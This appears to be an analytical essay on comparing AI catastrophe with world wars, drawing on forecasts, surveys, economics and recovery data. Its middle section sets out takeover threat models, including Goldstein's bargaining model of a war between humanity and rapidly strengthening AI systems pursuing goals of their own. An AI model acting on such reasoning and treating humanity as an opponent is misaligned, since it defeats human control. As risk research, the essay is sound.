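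Panels avoid the problem of payment, but nobody can yet check their forecasts of catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity at 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100. They put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the AI experts put it at 3%. All these forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT.

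By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions. Superforecasters and experts had done about equally well, and both had clearly beaten educated members of the public. This is some reason to trust the Wave 9 experts' 62% more than the public's 35%. But the superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, and the Wave 9 experts think catastrophe is much more likely if progress is rapid.

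AI models now make such forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard that combines weekly forecasts from several leading models. In September 2026, the median forecast of four models was a 0.47% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2030, rising to 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and their median was three times the experts' figure.

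The institute can ask models about many more thresholds than a human panel would tolerate. AIRO includes intermediate levels such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. These levels count cumulative harm from many incidents and can be met by financial damage instead of deaths, so raising them would not supply the missing forecast for an AI disaster on the scale of a world war.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but says researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to less conventional ones, including conditional questions like those about rapid and slow progress. AIRO's models also search the web before answering, so they may find the Wave 9 results. If their forecasts then moved closer to the experts' figures, that would be weak evidence that either group was right.

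## Where the comparison with a war breaks down

One well-known survey used a nuclear war as its threshold. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI behind chatbots, whether they agreed that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The analysis covered 327 people, about 5% of those who qualified by having published at least two recent papers in the field. Excluding the few who gave no opinion, 36% agreed.

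The 36% figure is the share of researchers who leaned towards calling a catastrophe plausible, not the probability they gave it. The survey had no neutral option and instructed people to choose "weakly agree" even if they had only a slight preference. A commenter on *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a post by a member of the survey team, wrote that one person might use "plausible" to mean a chance of at least 1%, while another might only mean that they would accept it as the plot of a film. If everyone who agreed meant 1% and everyone else meant zero, the average forecast would be 0.36%. If those who agreed meant 30%, it would be about 11%.

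News reports made the result sound more certain. Bove (2023), in *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, wrote that 36% of experts were "warning" of such a catastrophe. He attributed the finding to Stanford University, whose annual AI report had repeated it. IT-Online reported that more than a third of experts believed AI "will cause" one.

### What the researchers may have pictured

Nobody told the respondents how bad an all-out nuclear war would be. Willis and colleagues thought that one might kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, so two people could agree with the statement while picturing death tolls a factor of ten apart. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a scientific review requested by the US Congress, describes a single detonation and exchanges of 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. It does not estimate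 the harm from each, and warns that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions through fire, smoke and climate to the effects on society. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than exist today, so respondents who remembered those studies may have pictured a much larger war.

Respondents also pictured different causes. According to the post by the survey team member, some thought of an AI system that failed in unfamiliar conditions and set off a weapons launch. For them the catastrophe would be an actual nuclear war, so the comparison added nothing. Others objected to the word "decisions", because people choose how to train and use AI. A researcher who expected terrorists to design a virus with AI might have disagreed with the statement because the terrorists would have made the decision.

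Some respondents said they would have agreed with a less extreme comparison, so Michael and colleagues think the 36% figure understates how many researchers were seriously concerned. A question about a world war would probably have drawn more agreement, since anyone who thinks AI could plausibly do more harm than a nuclear war should also think it could do as much as the Second World War.

In *Nuclear-level catastrophe*, the futurist David Wood, writing as dw2 (2023), wanted the researchers to go back and ask people for their reasons over several rounds. Those reasons would have been especially useful because a disaster can kill as many people as a war and resemble it in almost no other way. Wood also regretted the choice of a whole century as the time frame.

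### Who could agree to stop

Wars often end because one side agrees to stop fighting, as Germany did in the 1918 armistice and Germany and Japan did when they surrendered in 1945. Only some AI disasters could end this way.

| Disaster | Who could agree to stop it | What else could end it |
|---|---|---|
| War between governments that AI helped to start | The governments | Defeat of one side |
| Engineered pandemic | Nobody, once the virus is spreading | Isolation, vaccines or immunity |
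| Attack on power grids | The attackers, if they still control their tools | Repairs and better defences |
| Conflict with AI systems about as powerful as humanity | Possibly the AI systems | Defeat of one side |
| Conflict with AI far more powerful than humanity | Probably nobody | Possibly nothing |
| Lesser harms that reinforce one another | No single group | Years of reform |

The hardest cases involve AI systems that fight humanity for goals of their own. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that researchers have focused on AI that carries out its assigned objective in an unexpected way and neglected the possibility that an AI would come to see humanity as a threat and try to eliminate it.

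The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, examines whether the two sides could reach a deal instead. He uses the bargaining model of war, which political scientists developed to explain why states fight even though fighting destroys things that both sides want. Two sides, A and B, compete for resources worth 1 in total. War destroys a share d, and the winner takes the rest. If A's chance of winning is p, then:

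A's expected gain from war = p × (1 − d)

B's expected gain from war = (1 − p) × (1 − d)

If two sides have even odds of winning a war, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake, each side can expect an average of 40% of the original total from fighting. Both would do better by splitting the resources equally without a war and keeping 50% each. This helps to explain why most conflicts never become wars.

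Goldstein gives three main reasons why people and AI systems might miss such a deal or fail to limit the fighting:

- They might disagree about who would win. If each side put its own chance at 80%, each would expect 0.64 from war, and no split could give both that much. Scores on AI benchmarks do not translate into odds of victory, there would be no earlier wars to learn from, and many people might assume that AI could not win.
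- The balance of power might shift. Suppose the AI systems' chance of winning is 30% now and will be 80% in a few years. Humanity can expect 0.56 from fighting now, but after the shift the AI systems would have no reason to offer it more than 0.36. Humanity would then have a motive to attack early, as Israel did in 1981 when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor.
- They might have no obvious limits to respect. Governments at war sometimes spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

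Goldstein illustrates the problem of limits by giving each side a choice between limited and total war. If both hold back, each gets 0.4, and if neither does, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies can base that judgement on precedents, such as the long avoidance of nuclear weapons, but there would be no precedents for a first war with AI.

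Goldstein explains how such a war might start and escalate, but the same problems would make it hard to end. Fighting could settle the disagreement about who was stronger, as it often does between states, but it would not make a promise more believable if one side was still rapidly gaining power. People would also need to know who could surrender on behalf of the AI systems. Goldstein considers a single superintelligent system, many identical copies and a loose alliance of different systems, and a truce with one member of such an alliance might not bind the others.

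Goldstein's argument applies only to AI with roughly human-level power. He excludes much stronger systems because they would lose so little by fighting that they would have no reason to bargain, and he compares them to people who step on anthills. Much weaker systems would pose little threat. But his argument about sudden gains in power suggests that AI might not stay between these extremes for long. If it passed through that range in a few months, there would be little time to negotiate.

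Goldstein's remedies include giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, and publishing a "price list" that matches each human city with a computing cluster. He also suggests trade, limits on the growth of AI capabilities, and political rights for AI systems. Some of this sounds far-fetched, but it follows from the model, in which peace is easier when both sides have something similar to lose.

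### Disasters too fast for mobilisation

The world wars lasted long enough for countries to reorganise. The United States entered the Second World War more than two years after it began in Europe, and then produced weapons for its allies as well as itself. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compiles data on wars since 1870 and on 60 economies, and finds that countries fighting a war outside their own territory had no fall in output on average, presumably because military spending made up for the losses from disrupted trade.

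Some AI disasters would kill people much faster than a world war. A disaster that killed 1% of humanity, or about 83 million people, in a week would kill nearly 12 million a day, more than 300 times the Second World War's average. Nuclear war is the only trigger now known that could plausibly kill so many people so quickly.

Even then, governments could try to limit the harm. The explosions would be over within days, but a famine caused by smoke in the atmosphere would develop over months and years, so governments could ration food and give people grain intended for livestock. A pandemic would allow more time, though perhaps not enough. The first Covid vaccines to pass large trials became available about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and a much deadlier virus could kill tens of millions of people in that time.

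Speed also makes mistakes harder to correct. Goldstein worries that AI systems would act so quickly that people would have to rush their responses and would make more errors. A government can replace a bad general or redesign a tank during a six-year war, but in a disaster that lasts a week it mostly has to use what it prepared beforehand, such as food stocks, protective masks and power stations that staff can run by hand. Emergency planners can't tell from the phrase "a disaster on the scale of a world war" which of these situations to prepare for.

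### What recovery depends on

Both world wars left most of humanity alive and able to rebuild. West Germany and Japan regained their pre-war output per head by the mid-1950s. But *Recovery from economic disasters* points out that a country that returns to its old level of output still hasn't made up the loss, because its economy would normally have grown in the meantime. A country that had been growing by 2% a year and took 15 years to return to its pre-war output would still be about 26% below the level it would have reached at that growth rate.

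Even a partial recovery is not guaranteed. Federle and colleagues found that output falls by nearly 10% and prices rise by about 20%, relative to pre-war trends, in the country where an average war takes place. *The Economic Consequences of War*, which covers 115 conflicts over the past 75 years, puts the average fall in output at 13% and finds no recovery even after a decade. Output fell further in civil wars than in wars between states. West Germany and Japan are therefore poor guides to what usually happens after a war, let alone after an AI disaster.

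Estimates for consumption are a little more hopeful. *Recovery from economic disasters* cites an estimate by Nakamura and colleagues that consumption falls by about 27% over six years in a typical disaster, and that roughly half of that loss is permanent.

Most wars also leave other countries able to help. In Federle and colleagues' data, a country that had bought imports worth 3% of its output from the war zone lost about 2% of its output. Countries that traded little with the war zone and didn't border it were largely unaffected. After 1945, the United States, whose mainland cities had escaped bombing, gave western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan. A pandemic or a worldwide failure of computer networks might leave no country able to help.

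Recovery from an AI disaster could in some ways be easier than recovery from a war. A virus would leave factories and railways standing, as would many attacks on software. After a pandemic the main shortage would be of people, and how soon the economy could restart would depend partly on whether enough of those who know how to run power stations and hospitals had survived.

A high death toll alone would probably not make recovery impossible. The Black Death killed a far larger share of humanity than either world war, and Europe still recovered, although its population took more than a century to do so. Extinction would rule out recovery, and an AI system that permanently kept control and stopped people from rebuilding might too. Under a permanent dictatorship, economic output could return to normal within a few years, but political freedom would never return.

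### Lost freedom, occupation and flight

Comparing disasters with wars draws attention to deaths and ruined cities. It could lead people to overlook a dictatorship that took power with almost no violence, even if its permanent rule were as harmful as Saeri and colleagues suggest.

Wars damage freedom too. Federle and colleagues found lasting declines in media freedom, judicial independence and the fairness of elections, mostly in the countries where the fighting took place. Much of eastern Europe remained under Soviet domination for more than four decades after the Second World War. But those regimes depended on large numbers of people who might refuse to obey. In October 1989, security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 protesters march through the city, and the East German government resigned a month later. A government with automated surveillance and armed robots would need the loyalty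 of far fewer people, which is the main reason to think an AI-supported dictatorship could last much longer.

Counting person-years under repression would allow a rough comparison. An army that occupied countries with 200 million people for four years would cause 800 million person-years of repression. A dictatorship that ruled one billion people for 50 years would cause 50 billion, more than 60 times as many. The years need to be weighted by how harsh the repression is, because otherwise a year under a mild autocracy would count the same as a year under Nazi occupation. Even so, the measure would include a kind of harm that a death toll leaves out.

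The comparison can also lead people to expect harms that an AI disaster would not cause. The Second World War drove tens of millions of people from their homes, and armies took millions of prisoners. Federle and colleagues count prisoners as casualties, along with the dead, missing and wounded. By this measure, casualties in wars between states average 3.5% of the pre-war population of the country where the fighting takes place. An engineered pandemic could kill a larger share of a country's population without anyone being taken prisoner. It would probably keep most people at home, and recovery would not involve removing an occupying army or redrawing borders.

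Forced displacement is harder to rule out. A months-long blackout could empty large cities, and people might flee a region where crops had failed. They might be able to return once power was restored or crops grew again, whereas many refugees from the Second World War could not go home because borders had changed or their governments would have persecuted them.

The world wars also included deliberate crimes that a death toll does not capture. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered six million Jews. An AI accident could kill as many people without anyone intending it, and the survivors would need compensation and an inquiry more than a war crimes tribunal.

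### Keep the comparison, or replace it?

The best argument for keeping the comparison is that people already understand it. Many have seen photographs of bombed cities or have relatives who died in one of the wars, while few can picture 83 million deaths. The comparison also distinguishes this kind of disaster from one that kills 51 people, even though California's law calls both catastrophic. Because the wars' losses were measured, researchers can compare them with an AI disaster's deaths, destroyed homes, and effects on output and consumption.

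Its main weakness is the word "war", which suggests an enemy, a deliberate attack and a military response. A government that took the word literally might spend money on weapons when it needed vaccines or spare transformers. A pandemic, a nuclear war or a plain number would each avoid some of these problems:

| Comparison | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| World war | Measured losses of many kinds | Suggests an enemy and years of fighting |
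| Pandemic | Needs no enemy | Suggests that buildings and machines survive |
| Nuclear war | Conveys sudden destruction | Nobody has measured the effects of a large one |
| Plain number of deaths | Means the same to everyone, once the counting rules are clear | Hard to picture, and leaves out other harms |

A pandemic is the best comparison for an engineered virus. The 1918 influenza killed about twice as many people as the First World War, by Steinhardt's estimates, but it did less economic damage. Marketplace (2009) reports 158 national depressions since 1870, defined as falls of at least 10% in output per head. The Second World War accounted for 25, the First World War for 23 and the influenza pandemic for 13. Using a pandemic as the general standard would therefore give too little weight to disasters that destroy infrastructure or shut down whole economies.

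Nuclear war is the weakest alternative. The only wartime nuclear attacks, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killed far fewer people than a large exchange would, so any estimate for a bigger war depends on the uncertain models that the National Academies reviewed. The comparison also makes it easy to assume that AI would do its damage by launching missiles.

A plain number is the easiest threshold to apply. If Michael and colleagues had asked about an event that killed at least 100 million people, respondents could still have disagreed about how plausible it was, but they would have had the same death toll in mind. But a researcher who most feared a permanent dictatorship with few deaths would have had to disagree with the statement, so the survey would have needed a separate question about political freedom.
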